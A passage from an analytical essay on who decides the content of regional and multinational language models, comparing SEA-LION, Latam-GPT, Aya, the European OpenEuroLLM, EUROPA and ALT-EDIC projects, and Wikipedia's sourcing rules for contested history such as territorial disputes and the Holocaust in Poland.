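The best-known complaint about SEA-LION concerns Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades from the mid-1960s. He took power amid massacres of suspected communists in which at least half a million people died, and in 1975 he invaded East Timor. Many Indonesians remember him for the long economic growth during his rule.

In early 2024 Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, compared three models' answers to a question about him. The answers from Llama 2 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, mentioned his poor record on human rights. SEA-LION's answer focused largely on his achievements.

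Fulcrum's account of an AI Singapore demonstration is rather different. Asked about Suharto's leadership style, SEA-LION did say that his rule could be called authoritarian, then described a prominent military leader with a vision of modernising Indonesia. GPT-4 and SeaLLM, a regional model from Alibaba, emphasised corruption and human rights. The article calls SEA-LION's answer more balanced and predicts that Indonesians will receive it well.

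In both accounts, SEA-LION described Suharto more favourably than GPT-4 did. Critics interviewed by Context offered an explanation. Nuurrianti Jalli of Oklahoma State University pointed out that several Southeast Asian governments restrict what people may publish, so a model trained on the surviving text may leave out abuses and corruption. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, saw a "real risk" that government-backed models would instil a revisionist view of history.

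Leslie Teo, who directs AI Singapore's products, replied that Western models have a West Coast American bias and are "very woke". He described the aim as rebalancing and said, "We are not saying ours is the only perspective."

Teo has a point, because an answer that opens with human rights also reflects a choice about what matters most. But someone has to decide on the balance, and here a team in Singapore decided how a model describes Suharto, an Indonesian ruler. Fulcrum's test of whether Indonesians would recognise the description also leaves out people in neighbouring East Timor, where Suharto is known above all for ordering the invasion.

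The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sources because it rests on a few answers from models that can answer differently each time. Nearly two-thirds of SEA-LION's corpus was English, which presumably included plenty of criticism of Suharto, so the gentler tone may have come from the regional text, from post-training or from chance. Controlled experiments would separate these causes better. Different local sources would not simply remove the bias, either. The Carnegie study warns that Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, appears mostly on social media, so a corpus of it may lean against the establishment.

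The answers also come from a model that AI Singapore has since replaced. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers a later SEA-LION built on Gemma 2. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries, with more than 300 others online, tried to provoke biased answers from it and three other models, in English and regional languages. They were looking for cultural stereotypes, so the exercise reveals little about how the models answer questions on dictators or borders. A current SEA-LION's answers about Suharto may well depend on which base model the user picks.

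### Latam-GPT and the institutions behind it

Latin America's project, Latam-GPT, has less money and many more partners. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads it with the backing of 65 institutions in 15 countries (Levy Daniel, 2026, *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America*). Other counts range from 33 formal alliances to more than 75 institutions, depending on the date and the definition of participation. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, told the Chilean broadcaster TVR that many of the project's more than 100 collaborators were volunteers (*Latam GPT*).

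Levy Daniel names CAF (the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean), the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry as funders. Accounts differ on who paid how much. Euronews' *What is Latam-GPT* (2026) gives a total of $550,000, mainly from CAF. Rivero reports about the same total, but with about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF. *ILIA 2025* (2025), an index of AI in the region that CENIA produces with the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, puts the investment close to $3 million, most of it from CENIA's own resources. That figure probably includes costs that the others leave out. In two of the three accounts, CENIA, which makes the final decisions, also paid the most.

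CENIA started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Amazon's cloud. Levy Daniel found that the launch, which Chile's president attended, barely mentioned this and presented the model as made by and for Latin America. CENIA also used OpenAI's software to build Copuchat, its public chatbot that collects conversations for training. In October 2026, Microsoft also promised $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, as TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports.

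The new text from Latin America's libraries and universities amounts to about 297 billion tokens, or about 2% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta had trained the base model, Llama 3.1. Text added late in training can have more influence than its share suggests, but the rest of the training data reflects Meta's choices.

### Who picks the documents

At one point CENIA had about 130 people from its partner institutions in four working groups, covering data, the main training, ethics, and alignment and evaluation. Partners choose what to contribute, and CENIA assembles it. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that the early collection of nearly three million documents included books, Wikipedia entries and texts obtained through agreements with libraries and universities. Brazil and Mexico supplied most of the collection.

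Some of this material would be awkward for any government. El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa* mentions unpublished documents on human rights violations in Uruguay and verbatim records of national congresses. Brookings adds court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia. The Uruguayan files, which a commercial web crawl would probably miss, are the kind of source SEA-LION's critics wanted.

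The textbooks raise a different issue, because countries maintain their national narratives most carefully in schoolbooks. In the War of the Pacific, from 1879 to 1884, Chile defeated Bolivia and Peru, took provinces from Peru and left Bolivia without a coast. Bolivia still wants access to the sea, and in 2018 it lost a case about it against Chile at the International Court of Justice. The Latam-GPT corpus covers all three countries, and a Chilean institution makes the final decisions about it. The regional supercomputer planned for future training belongs to the University of Tarapacá in Arica, a city that Chile captured from Peru in that war.

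Latam-GPT's model card, the description its makers publish with the model, lists historical events and politics among the topics of the corpus. The copy on Hugging Face contains no rule for questions on which members disagree. In it, the makers ask anyone who builds a product on the model to define their own usage policies, filters and limits. Soto made the same point in *ILIA 2025*: "We provide the engine; you choose how to drive it."

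This avoids an argument among 15 countries and makes sense for a tax or school application, but it works less well for the war in which Bolivia lost its coast. CENIA released a model already trained on example conversations to answer questions, so anyone who asks about the lost coast gets an account of it, whether or not a committee ever discussed one.

The dispute over the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas, would test the project differently. Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them, but Britain is not part of the project, and most Latin American governments support Argentina. The regional text therefore probably leans towards Argentina, while the English text Llama was trained on contains far more of the British view. No partner has an obvious reason to object to a shift in Argentina's favour, so a regional lead institution could take a side without noticing.

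### What the partners received

Schmidt argued that good results can make up for limited participation. A lead institution relies heavily on this, so the quality of its model matters more than it did for BigScience.

CENIA delivered Latam-GPT later than planned. El Cronista expected the launch in June 2025, Context expected it in September, and *ILIA 2025* expected a preliminary version by the end of the year. CENIA launched the model in February 2026 and released the weights on 1 June. By July, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page listed the main model and a small program that estimates perplexity. CENIA had also published two sets of test questions about the region, but according to the model card, the corpus, a catalogue of its sources and a technical report were still to come. Partners could therefore use the model before they could check how much of their material CENIA had included or what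 it had left out.

Latam-GPT's weights came without test results, so a researcher who blogs as vgaraujov tested the model in Spanish and reported the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. The comparison included Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, which is built on the same base model, and two newer models less than half the size.

| Test (percentage correct) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
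|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, 500 questions checked by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: general knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Two years of collecting text gave Latam-GPT a lead of about two points over Llama on CHOCLO. Its lead on Trueque was 13 questions out of 500, which could be luck, and Gemma beat both models there by a wide margin. On general reasoning, Latam-GPT fell almost 16 points behind Llama. vgaraujov thinks the most likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but proving it would take an intermediate version that CENIA has not released. vgaraujov's companion post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, concludes that a team that adapts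 an old base model inherits its limits. It suggests that the collected text and test questions may outlast the model, because they can improve any later one.

These results come from single runs by one person, and another AI model graded the answers to the two regional tests. CENIA wrote both tests, which may have suited its own corpus. Even so, the results weaken the claim that partners gain more from a finished regional model than from a say in its contents. A Peruvian ministry that only wants accurate answers in Spanish might do better with Gemma.

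Using the model is also expensive. Its weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, so running it requires several high-end processors, and Levy Daniel asks who in the region has the machines and engineers for this. *ILIA 2025* identifies 15 public-service projects that use Latam-GPT directly or indirectly, under a programme led by the Chilean government. So far Chile, which leads the Latam-GPT project, seems to be getting much of the practical benefit.

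### Aya: thousands of contributors, one timetable

Aya, led by the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, gave outsiders a larger part of the work. More than 3,000 people contributed to a model covering 101 languages. Volunteer leads for individual languages recruited speakers and kept the work going, while Cohere's staff set the structure and the deadlines.

The volunteers worked on post-training, a stage in which most projects involve few outsiders. They wrote questions and answers in their own languages and corrected each other's, producing about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. The project used existing datasets and machine translation for the remaining languages and for much of the total volume. A Yoruba speaker who wrote an answer about a local ruler influenced the model's behaviour more directly than a library that contributes a million pages to a corpus.

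Cohere kept control of decisions above the level of the individual example. The first Aya model, released in February 2024, used Google's mT5 as its base and so inherited the sampling exponent of 0.3 that Google's team had chosen years earlier. Three months later Cohere released Aya 23, one of the models in IMDA's test, which used one of Cohere's own base models. Cohere cut the number of languages from 101 to 23, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, to give each language more of the model's capacity.

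That was a defensible technical decision, because a model's limited capacity is shared among its languages. It would have been very hard to reach by consensus, since many volunteers would have had to agree to drop their own languages, but Cohere could decide without them. The volunteers' examples remain free for anyone to use, but they had no power to keep their languages in the next release.

### Whether supplying text buys a say

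In all three projects, contributors control little beyond what they contribute. Cambodian and Thai media companies gave text to SEA-LION, but AI Singapore chose the base models. Brazil and Mexico provided most of the early Latam-GPT documents, but CENIA remained in charge of the project. Cohere picked the languages for Aya, while volunteers wrote the answers.

Partners do have influence through their staff. Someone in Latam-GPT's ethics or data group can argue for a source or against a filter, and a lead institution that depends on volunteers has good reason to listen. Levy Daniel doubts that unpaid work can sustain the project for long, which gives the volunteers some bargaining power. But the published record includes none of these arguments, so we cannot tell how often a partner changed CENIA's decisions.

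The threat to withhold text is stronger, but it works only until the text is delivered. Before a national library hands over its archive, it can ask for a seat on the governing body, a veto over certain uses or access to the model before release. After training, nobody can cleanly remove the archive from the weights. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends agreeing at the start who owns a community's language data and who makes decisions about it. It points to Māori data governance in New Zealand and to data trusts, in which trustees exercise the rights on the community's behalf.

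A partner that loses an argument can also adapt the finished model, as Indonesian companies did with SEA-LION to make Sahabat-AI. Latam-GPT can also be adapted under Meta's licence, which is why its official name begins with "Llama". This helps members with their own engineers and computers most, and they probably already had the most influence.

### The island under a lead institution

If the national AI institute of C leads work on the model that A, B and C want, it signs separate contracts with the archives of A and B, builds on Gemma because the software is ready, and gives the two archives a 60 to 40 split. The three countries don't meet to discuss the exponent. When an engineer notices that the draft model assigns the island to A, the institute's staff write a few hundred examples that report both claims. This all takes a week, and the model comes out on time.

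B may be satisfied. C has no claim and needs both archives for the next version, so it has good reason to be fair. But B has no right to insist on fair treatment. If C's government later signs a fishing agreement with A, the institute can drop the examples from the next release, and B will find out at the same time as its citizens.

The project could instead move to A's institute, which has more money and the better computer. Even if the institute follows the same rule and publishes the same answer, B's newspapers will read every sentence for signs of A's schoolbooks, much as a Bolivian might read a Chilean model's account of the coast. B has the best chance of preventing this before it sends its 2 billion tokens, when it can make delivery conditional on a written rule about the island, a list of the sources used and a test of the answer by its own people before release. A's institute might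 refuse and train without B's archive, in which case the model's information about the island would come mainly from A's side and from whatever Google had collected.

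## Governments and law set the terms: the European projects

Under a lead institution, B has no right to fair treatment, but law could give it one. If a statute entitled every member to a list of the sources, B could go to court to get the list instead of relying on C's goodwill.

Supporters of public control also argue that taxpayers help pay for these models, and schools and ministries will use them, so the rules should come from governments that voters can remove. Nobody elected BigScience's chairs or AI Singapore's engineers, and their idea of a balanced answer may be unusual in the countries that use the models. Laws are also published in advance, bind every member and can be enforced in court. In Scharpf's terms, this is an argument from input legitimacy.

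The European Union is a good place to test this view because it both funds multinational models and regulates the data that goes into them.

### OpenEuroLLM and its grant

OpenEuroLLM started in early 2025 and is building a family of open models for Europe's languages. Its budget is 37.4 million euros, of which 20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme, according to heise online's *Language model*. The EU money comes with a grant agreement, a contract that requires the partners to deliver specified results to the European Commission by fixed dates.

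The project has 20 partners. *OpenEuroLLM*, a page of the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, lists 19 of them, from nine countries, including six from Germany. Charles University in Prague coordinates the work, and Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chip maker AMD, co-leads it. The project covers the languages of Poland, Hungary, Greece and the other Balkan states, but none of the 19 listed partners is from those countries. Some of their governments are represented indirectly through one partner, ALT-EDIC, the states' joint body for language technology.

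The partners divide the project into work packages, each with its own leaders. The University of Oslo and Prompsit, a Spanish company, lead the one on training data. Separate tasks cover legal issues, the data's compliance with regulation, and the composition of the final dataset. A technical team therefore handles questions such as how much Greek text to use.

OpenEuroLLM gets outside advice from an Open Strategic Partnership Board, whose job is to help keep the models, data and tests open and easy to adapt. The project's timetable, *OELLM's Deliverables*, schedules the written report on the board's advice for 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models. The board can influence the project earlier, but outsiders may not learn what it recommended until training is over.

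The same timetable set 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models, the texts used to train them and the code for testing them. Before that date the project had mainly published research tools. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) announced small models, each trained on a single language. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) described plans for an 8-billion-parameter model, followed by a larger one. The project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, warned that finding enough computing power for the final models remained a significant challenge, even though the project had by then secured over 10 million processor hours on four public supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

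The project has also trained 2-billion-parameter models on different mixes of languages to find the proportions that perform best. Engineers can then choose sampling weights by measuring performance, which works well while all the partners want the same thing, such as fluent Latvian. But test scores can't settle how much of each partner's archive to use.

### How a source gets in

The best evidence on sources is a report on the project's catalogue of training data, *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025). It describes a procedure that admits whole datasets, some with billions of pages. BigScience's volunteers could nominate a single newspaper or radio station, but in this project a newspaper enters as a tiny part of a collection that someone else compiled.

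The partners first discuss which datasets matter most and agree on a list of priorities. A dataset then has to meet three main criteria:

- it is generally accessible, for example by public download;
- it has a licence or clear terms of use;
- its terms do not explicitly restrict changing it or training language models on it.

One team member becomes the dataset's curator and loads it, documents it and answers questions about it. Oepen and colleagues stress that adding a dataset to the catalogue implies no judgement about whether it is legally or technically suitable. That has to be decided in later tasks.

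By July 2025 the catalogue held five datasets, about 110 terabytes of compressed text. Only HPLT came from an EU-funded project. Hugging Face made the two FineWeb collections, Google made MADLAD-400 and Nvidia made Nemotron-CC, so American companies had already made most of the filtering choices.

Oepen and colleagues counted the text in each target language in the three broad multilingual datasets. For some pairs of neighbours with a history of conflict, the balance depends heavily on the dataset:

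| Language | FineWeb 2 (billion tokens) | HPLT 2.0 (billion tokens) | MADLAD-400 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 16.3 | 14.8 | 0.06 |
| Croatian | 11.9 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Serbian | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Greek | 51.0 | 115.6 | 31.8 |
| Turkish | 80.0 | 85.6 | 55.3 |

In FineWeb 2, Bosnian has more text than either Croatian or Serbian. In MADLAD-400 it has almost none, so a model trained on this dataset alone would learn about the siege of Sarajevo mostly from text in other languages. Greece and Turkey disagree about parts of the Aegean Sea, and HPLT has more Greek than Turkish, while the other two datasets have more Turkish. Some of these differences are only in labelling, because the software that identifies languages for the datasets easily confuses Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which are very similar.

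All three datasets were acceptable for the catalogue. A lawyer who checks licences and terms of use has no reason to prefer one balance of Greek and Turkish to another. If the project combines the datasets, an engineer still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### What "European values" means in practice

Announcements of the European projects often invoke values. When the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium that is to build a much larger model, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen promised to match the best "while staying true to our values". The projects' requirements for themselves are more exact. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* gives three aims, "truly open", "compliant" and "diverse".

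Openness means publishing the models with their training data, code and test methods. This would have helped Latam-GPT's partners, who received the weights before the list of sources. Openness lets B check what the model learned from, but only after training.

Compliance means obeying EU law when selecting and combining data. Oepen and colleagues name four texts:

- The General Data Protection Regulation limits the use of personal data.
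- The Copyright Directive lets developers analyse text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.
- The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training content.
- A code of practice under that act suggests how to respect opt-outs when collecting web pages.

These rules can alter the mix of accounts of a war in a model's training data, even though they don't dictate what the model says about it. Newspapers that depend on selling their articles have good reason to opt out, while a foreign ministry wants everyone to read its press releases. A corpus that respects every opt-out will therefore probably contain relatively more official text and less journalism. The law may thus favour governments over their critics, although it doesn't favour any particular country.

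The project treats diversity mainly as language coverage and chooses languages largely by political status. The preliminary list of July 2025 has 36 languages: the 24 official EU languages, three that are co-official within member states, seven from candidate countries, and Icelandic and Norwegian. The list omits Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, which were in the original plan. It also omits Russian, the first language of about a third of Latvia's population. Latvian and Russian speakers there often remember the Soviet victory of 1945 very differently, but the list includes only Latvian. Luxembourgish is missing because it is not an official EU language, even though Luxembourg belongs to ALT-EDIC.

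So far, "European values" has meant openness, legality and languages, with no position on content comparable to the Swiss constitutional values in Apertus's charter.

### EUROPA: public money, private lead

EUROPA adds a fourth meaning, European control. It plans a model with over 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The Commission picked EUROPA on 19 June 2026 through a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The prize is up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year.

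Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre, describes the contest rules in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. Industry bidders had to be based in the EU and under EU control, and the model had to comply with the AI Act and have open weights. Academic institutions could take part, but a private company had to lead.

That company is Domyn, a Milan firm formerly called iGenius that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. It has already built a model with 263 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Trabucchi reports in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that the consortium formed specifically for the contest.

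Neither the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026) nor Domyn's statement (2026) names any member other than Domyn or explains how the consortium makes decisions. Domyn's founder, Uljan Sharka, says the model will reflect "Europe's knowledge, languages and values" but does not say who will select the knowledge.

Based on public information, EUROPA looks like a lead institution with a government sponsor. Elected governments influenced the model's size, its languages and the builder's ownership. The announcements don't specify whether anyone outside the consortium will have a say in the model's sources or behaviour rules, so they offer little evidence that public funding brings public control over content.

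### ALT-EDIC: seats and votes

ALT-EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies, is the only one of the three bodies that has states as members. It is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU states run a digital project together. The European Commission set it up in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024) at the request of 11 states, with its seat in Villers-Cotterêts, France. It collects language data and funds and coordinates model projects. According to ÚFAL, the computational linguistics institute at Charles University, OpenEuroLLM builds the base models, and LLMs4EU, a project that ALT-EDIC coordinates, develops models for particular uses.

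The membership list below comes from the European Commission. The voting rights come from the general law on EDICs (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

| Status | Who | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Member states (17) | France, Spain, Italy, Greece, Ireland, Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Bulgaria | Yes, in return for a contribution in money or in kind |
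| Region | Flanders | Depends on ALT-EDIC's statutes |
| Observer states (8) | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia | No |
| European Commission | Takes part in the assembly | No vote, but a veto on decisions that concern only actions funded by centrally managed EU programmes |

Germany and Sweden are on neither list, although institutions from both countries belong to OpenEuroLLM. Another European Commission page gives the number of observers as nine instead of eight, but no date that would explain the difference.

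The assembly of members has full decision-making powers, including adopting the budget and appointing a director. If companies or other bodies join, the states must still jointly hold a majority of the votes, however much money the others contribute. The assembly must publish its decisions within 15 days, so B would get earlier notice from such a body than from most companies.

The law leaves the division of votes among the states to each consortium's statutes. It requires the Commission to publish some parts of those statutes, but not the voting rules. The published extracts for ALT-EDIC cover its name, seat, duration, liability and taxes. They don't show how many votes each state has or what majority a decision needs.

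The assembly's link to elections is also weaker than the term "member state" suggests. The law lets a state send a public body, or a private one with a public mission, in its place. According to CNR-ILC's *ALT-EDIC*, Italy takes part through two research institutes and Cineca. On 18 June 2026 the assembly chose Italy's representative, Fabio Pianesi of the research foundation Fondazione Bruno Kessler, as its chair. Such specialists understand training data far better than most ministers would, but voters have no practical way to reward or punish them.

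### When both accounts are lawful

Law is useful for deciding what to exclude. EU rules require member states to punish public denial of the Holocaust in at least some circumstances, so a consortium can defer to elected governments' decision rather than reopen the question. But most disputes over a national narrative involve two accounts that people may lawfully publish, and sometimes parliaments have endorsed both.

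OpenEuroLLM's target languages include Polish and Ukrainian, and the two countries' official views of the Ukrainian Insurgent Army differ. In 1943 and 1944, the army killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians in Volhynia and eastern Galicia. The lower house of Poland's parliament called the killings genocide in 2016. A Ukrainian law of 2015 honours the army's members as fighters for independence and declares it unlawful to publicly deny that their struggle was legitimate. A model can probably respect both positions by reporting the killings and each country's view of the army. Neither text specifies which position the model should present first or whether it should itself use the word genocide, and it is uncertain whether laws written for human speakers apply to a model's output.

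Stricter memory laws would force a consortium to choose whose law to follow. If it removes whatever any member forbids, each parliament can delete the other side's account by banning it, which is a form of capture. If it removes only what every member forbids, a member may have to help build a model whose answers break its own law. Following the law of the country where the consortium has its seat would be simpler, but the host would then decide for every member. The law on EDICs uses the host's law to fill gaps in the rules on a consortium's internal functioning, but it has no equivalent rule for a model's output.

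A consortium might avoid the problem by relying on text the governments have already agreed on. Treaties and joint statements contain wording that member states have accepted in their own languages, but they are a poor source on matters the governments have never agreed about. In July 2026 the Commission's translation department released a model trained on multilingual text from the EU's institutions, according to Slator, a news site on the language industry. The department built it on Mixtral, however, which the French company Mistral had trained on text from elsewhere.

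### Sanctions on Russian state media

Sanctions are the clearest case of governments excluding a source because of its content. In March 2022 the EU banned the broadcasting of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and it later added others, including the newspapers Izvestia and Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The ban covers anyone who helps distribute their content, including internet providers.

The ban probably has little effect on training corpora. The rules deal with delivering content to an audience and do not mention training a model. The English part of FineWeb combines 104 web crawls, many of them older than the ban, and an American crawler can still reach pages that European providers block. Leaving out Russian as a target language would not exclude RT, which has also published in English, French, German, Spanish and Serbian. None of the catalogue's three criteria concerns the publisher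 of an individual page, so somebody would have to filter the datasets by web address to keep these outlets out.

Publishing the corpus could be riskier than training on it. OpenEuroLLM has promised to release its training texts, and if these include RT articles, a strict lawyer might consider the release a form of distribution. The promise to publish could therefore lead the project to remove text that a more secretive developer would keep.

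### Is a legal minimum enough?

Defenders of the European approach can reply that the law should not decide how a model describes contested history, because free countries let people argue about it. A government that dictated a model's account of a border would be doing what critics feared when they read SEA-LION's answers about Suharto. On this view, the consortium should obey the law, publish its sources and leave the rest to professionals. Most users will ask about practical matters such as tax forms, and anyone who wants a different tone can adapt the open model.

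This is persuasive for a base model and for a catalogue of datasets, since nobody consults either one about an island. It also explains how 20 institutions could agree on common criteria so early, since they didn't have to agree about history. But once a consortium trains a model to answer questions, a legal minimum leaves too many possible answers, and the members still need a procedure for choosing among them. Somebody has to write the training examples, and a small member may be unable to adapt the model afterwards.

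### The island under law

Suppose EU states A, B and C set up an EDIC with its seat in C. All three contribute, so they all vote. The archives of A and B meet the criteria for the catalogue, and both territorial claims are lawful. B's newspapers opt out of AI training to protect their income, while A's foreign ministry releases 40 years of statements about the island for free reuse. The engineers try several mixes on small models and keep the one with the best scores in mathematics and grammar, which happens to contain twice as much text from A as from B.

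B's representative, a linguist, asks the assembly for a rule that the model must report both claims. C's lawyer advises that no law requires such a rule, and the assembly refers the matter to the post-training team. The assembly publishes that decision within 15 days, soon enough for B's newspapers to turn it into a scandal. B's parliament responds by banning descriptions of the island as A's, and a month later A's parliament bans descriptions of it as B's. To obey both laws, the consortium's legal team removes every page from both archives that assigns the island to anyone. The model still answers the question, but now mostly from English-language web pages that neither parliament controls.

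## Rules about sources decide each dispute: Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have dealt with disputes like this since 2001, and their rules would forbid what the two parliaments did. An editor may not remove B's claim just because A denies it. The article should report both claims, name who makes each one, and give each space roughly in proportion to its coverage in reliable published sources.

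Supporters of this approach argue that people who will never agree on history can still agree on which sources count and how to weigh them. A historian from A and a historian from B can both accept that a peer-reviewed book outranks a ministry's press release, especially before they know which side the rule will favour. They can also both accept the sentence "B claims the island", which is true whoever owns it. The goal in the original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy was writing on which "both supporters and opponents can agree", though it included the caveat that some ideologues would accept nothing but a forceful statement of their own view.

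Standing rules also save work, because Wikipedia's editors start a dispute with existing criteria, while BigScience's groups had to talk through each objection from the beginning. Nobody needs to trust the person who wrote a sentence, because readers can look up the source.

Wikipedia is probably the largest attempt by people from mutually hostile countries to write one account of their history together, though it is not a consortium and does not train models. It still matters directly to models because chatbots get much of their information from it, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025).

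### Neutrality, verifiability and due weight

Wikipedia has three core content policies. Verifiability means that people can check every claim against a reliable source, meaning a published one with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking. Even an editor who is certain a claim is true needs such a source. The ban on original research stops editors from drawing new conclusions, for example by measuring the distance from the island to each coast and awarding it to B.

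The third policy, neutral point of view, requires editors to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Wikipedia calls this due weight. A view's popularity among editors or the general public doesn't count. Editors usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. The policy gives the example of a sentence that sets the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust against David Irving's denial of it. Giving each man half the sentence might lead a reader to conclude that historians are divided.

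Two of the policy's instructions conflict in hard cases. Editors may not state seriously contested assertions as facts, but they may not present uncontested facts as opinions either. They must therefore decide whether a dispute is serious, which depends on whose disagreement they count.

### The list of rated sources

Editors kept arguing about the same newspapers, so they began to list the results. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* summarises past discussions and rates each source, for example as "generally reliable" or "generally unreliable". It covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a newspaper missing from it may still be reliable.

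A source's rating can depend on the subject. In June 2024, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They still considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it.

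The harshest rating short of a technical block is "deprecated", which means editors should avoid a source in nearly all cases. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, this takes a formal public discussion. Such discussions can overlook individual sources. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, part of the same list, records that editors deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine in 2019 along with a batch of outlets they associated with Russian disinformation. A year later, someone pointed out that nobody had discussed this channel specifically. Editors then reviewed it separately and rated it "generally unreliable".

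A consortium could use a list like this to build its corpus. OpenEuroLLM's criteria don't cover who published a page, and the list would fill that gap. It would need to be far longer than Wikipedia's, because a web corpus draws on millions of sites.

### The island article, step by step

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the island begins by saying that it belongs to A. An editor from B changes this to B, and an editor from A changes it back.

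They should then move to the talk page, the public discussion page attached to every article. B's editor cites newspapers and A's editor cites ministry statements. A third editor finds 12 academic histories. Eight treat ownership as unresolved, three favour A and one favours B. Under due weight, the article can no longer say that the island belongs to A. It might open by saying that A governs the island and B claims it, and then explain both cases, giving A's somewhat more space.

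If A's editor objects that a foundation in B paid for two of the histories, either side can go to a noticeboard. There, editors who have never worked on the article discuss one narrow question, in this case whether the two books are reliable.

If the dispute continues, somebody opens a request for comment, which invites the whole community to answer a neutrally worded question, usually for about 30 days. An experienced editor who took no part in the dispute then closes the discussion and summarizes the decision. The closer judges the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes, so 40 editors from A who write only that the island is theirs should lose to three who cite the histories.

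The closer's independence matters a great deal. In a complaint on Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement page, an editor was accused of closing a request about the opening section of the Israel–Hamas war article within a few hours, after three people had responded, despite having already argued over the same paragraph. Researchers who examined 7,316 requests found that many were never formally closed.

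The last step is the Arbitration Committee, 15 volunteers whom editors elect. It can ban people from a topic or the whole site, but it rules only on editors' conduct and leaves content to editors. It might ban A's editor for insults or for secretly recruiting friends, but it would not decide whose island it is. Editors closed a separate Mediation Committee for content disputes after it heard only five cases in three years, The Signpost reported.

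This division makes sense because fifteen volunteers cannot be experts on every war, and every nationalist group would want to control a committee with the power to settle historical truth. But the division also makes a polite editor who misuses sources much harder to stop than a rude one who uses them well.

### The Holocaust in Poland

The best-documented example concerns Poland, where the German occupiers murdered about three million Polish Jews. Thousands of Poles risked their lives to hide Jews, while others blackmailed, betrayed or killed them. How much weight to give each of these facts is a political matter. In 2018, Poland's parliament made it a crime to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes, then dropped the criminal penalties a few months later.

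In *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), historians Jan Grabowski of the University of Ottawa and Shira Klein of Chapman University accused a group of committed editors of promoting the version of Holocaust history that right-wing Polish nationalists prefer. They argued that English Wikipedia's articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and suggested that most Jews had supported Communism. According to The Panther's *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia’s historical accounts*, they read dozens of articles and hundreds of the related pages where editors argue over wording, ask about sources and bring cases to the arbitrators.

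In an earlier case, a false claim met Wikipedia's requirement for a published source. For about 15 years, English Wikipedia carried the claim that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw where they gassed some 200,000 people, mostly Poles. The claim came from a retired judge's book, which historians reject. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz exposed the error in 2019.

TeBlunthuis reviewed the paper in the research column of The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, and accepted its main finding (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023). Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist who shares the column's byline, was one of the editors the paper criticised. The Polish Council of Christians and Jews (PRCHiZ) links to his reply in the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, and to replies by Richard Tylman and an editor called Volunteer Marek, on its page *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the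 History of the Holocaust* (2023). Critics of the paper disputed its reading of individual edits and said it relied too much on the account of an editor whom Wikipedia had banned.

The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative in March 2023 and closed it that May. Three remedies matter most here:

- It barred three editors from the topic. They came from both sides of the quarrel.
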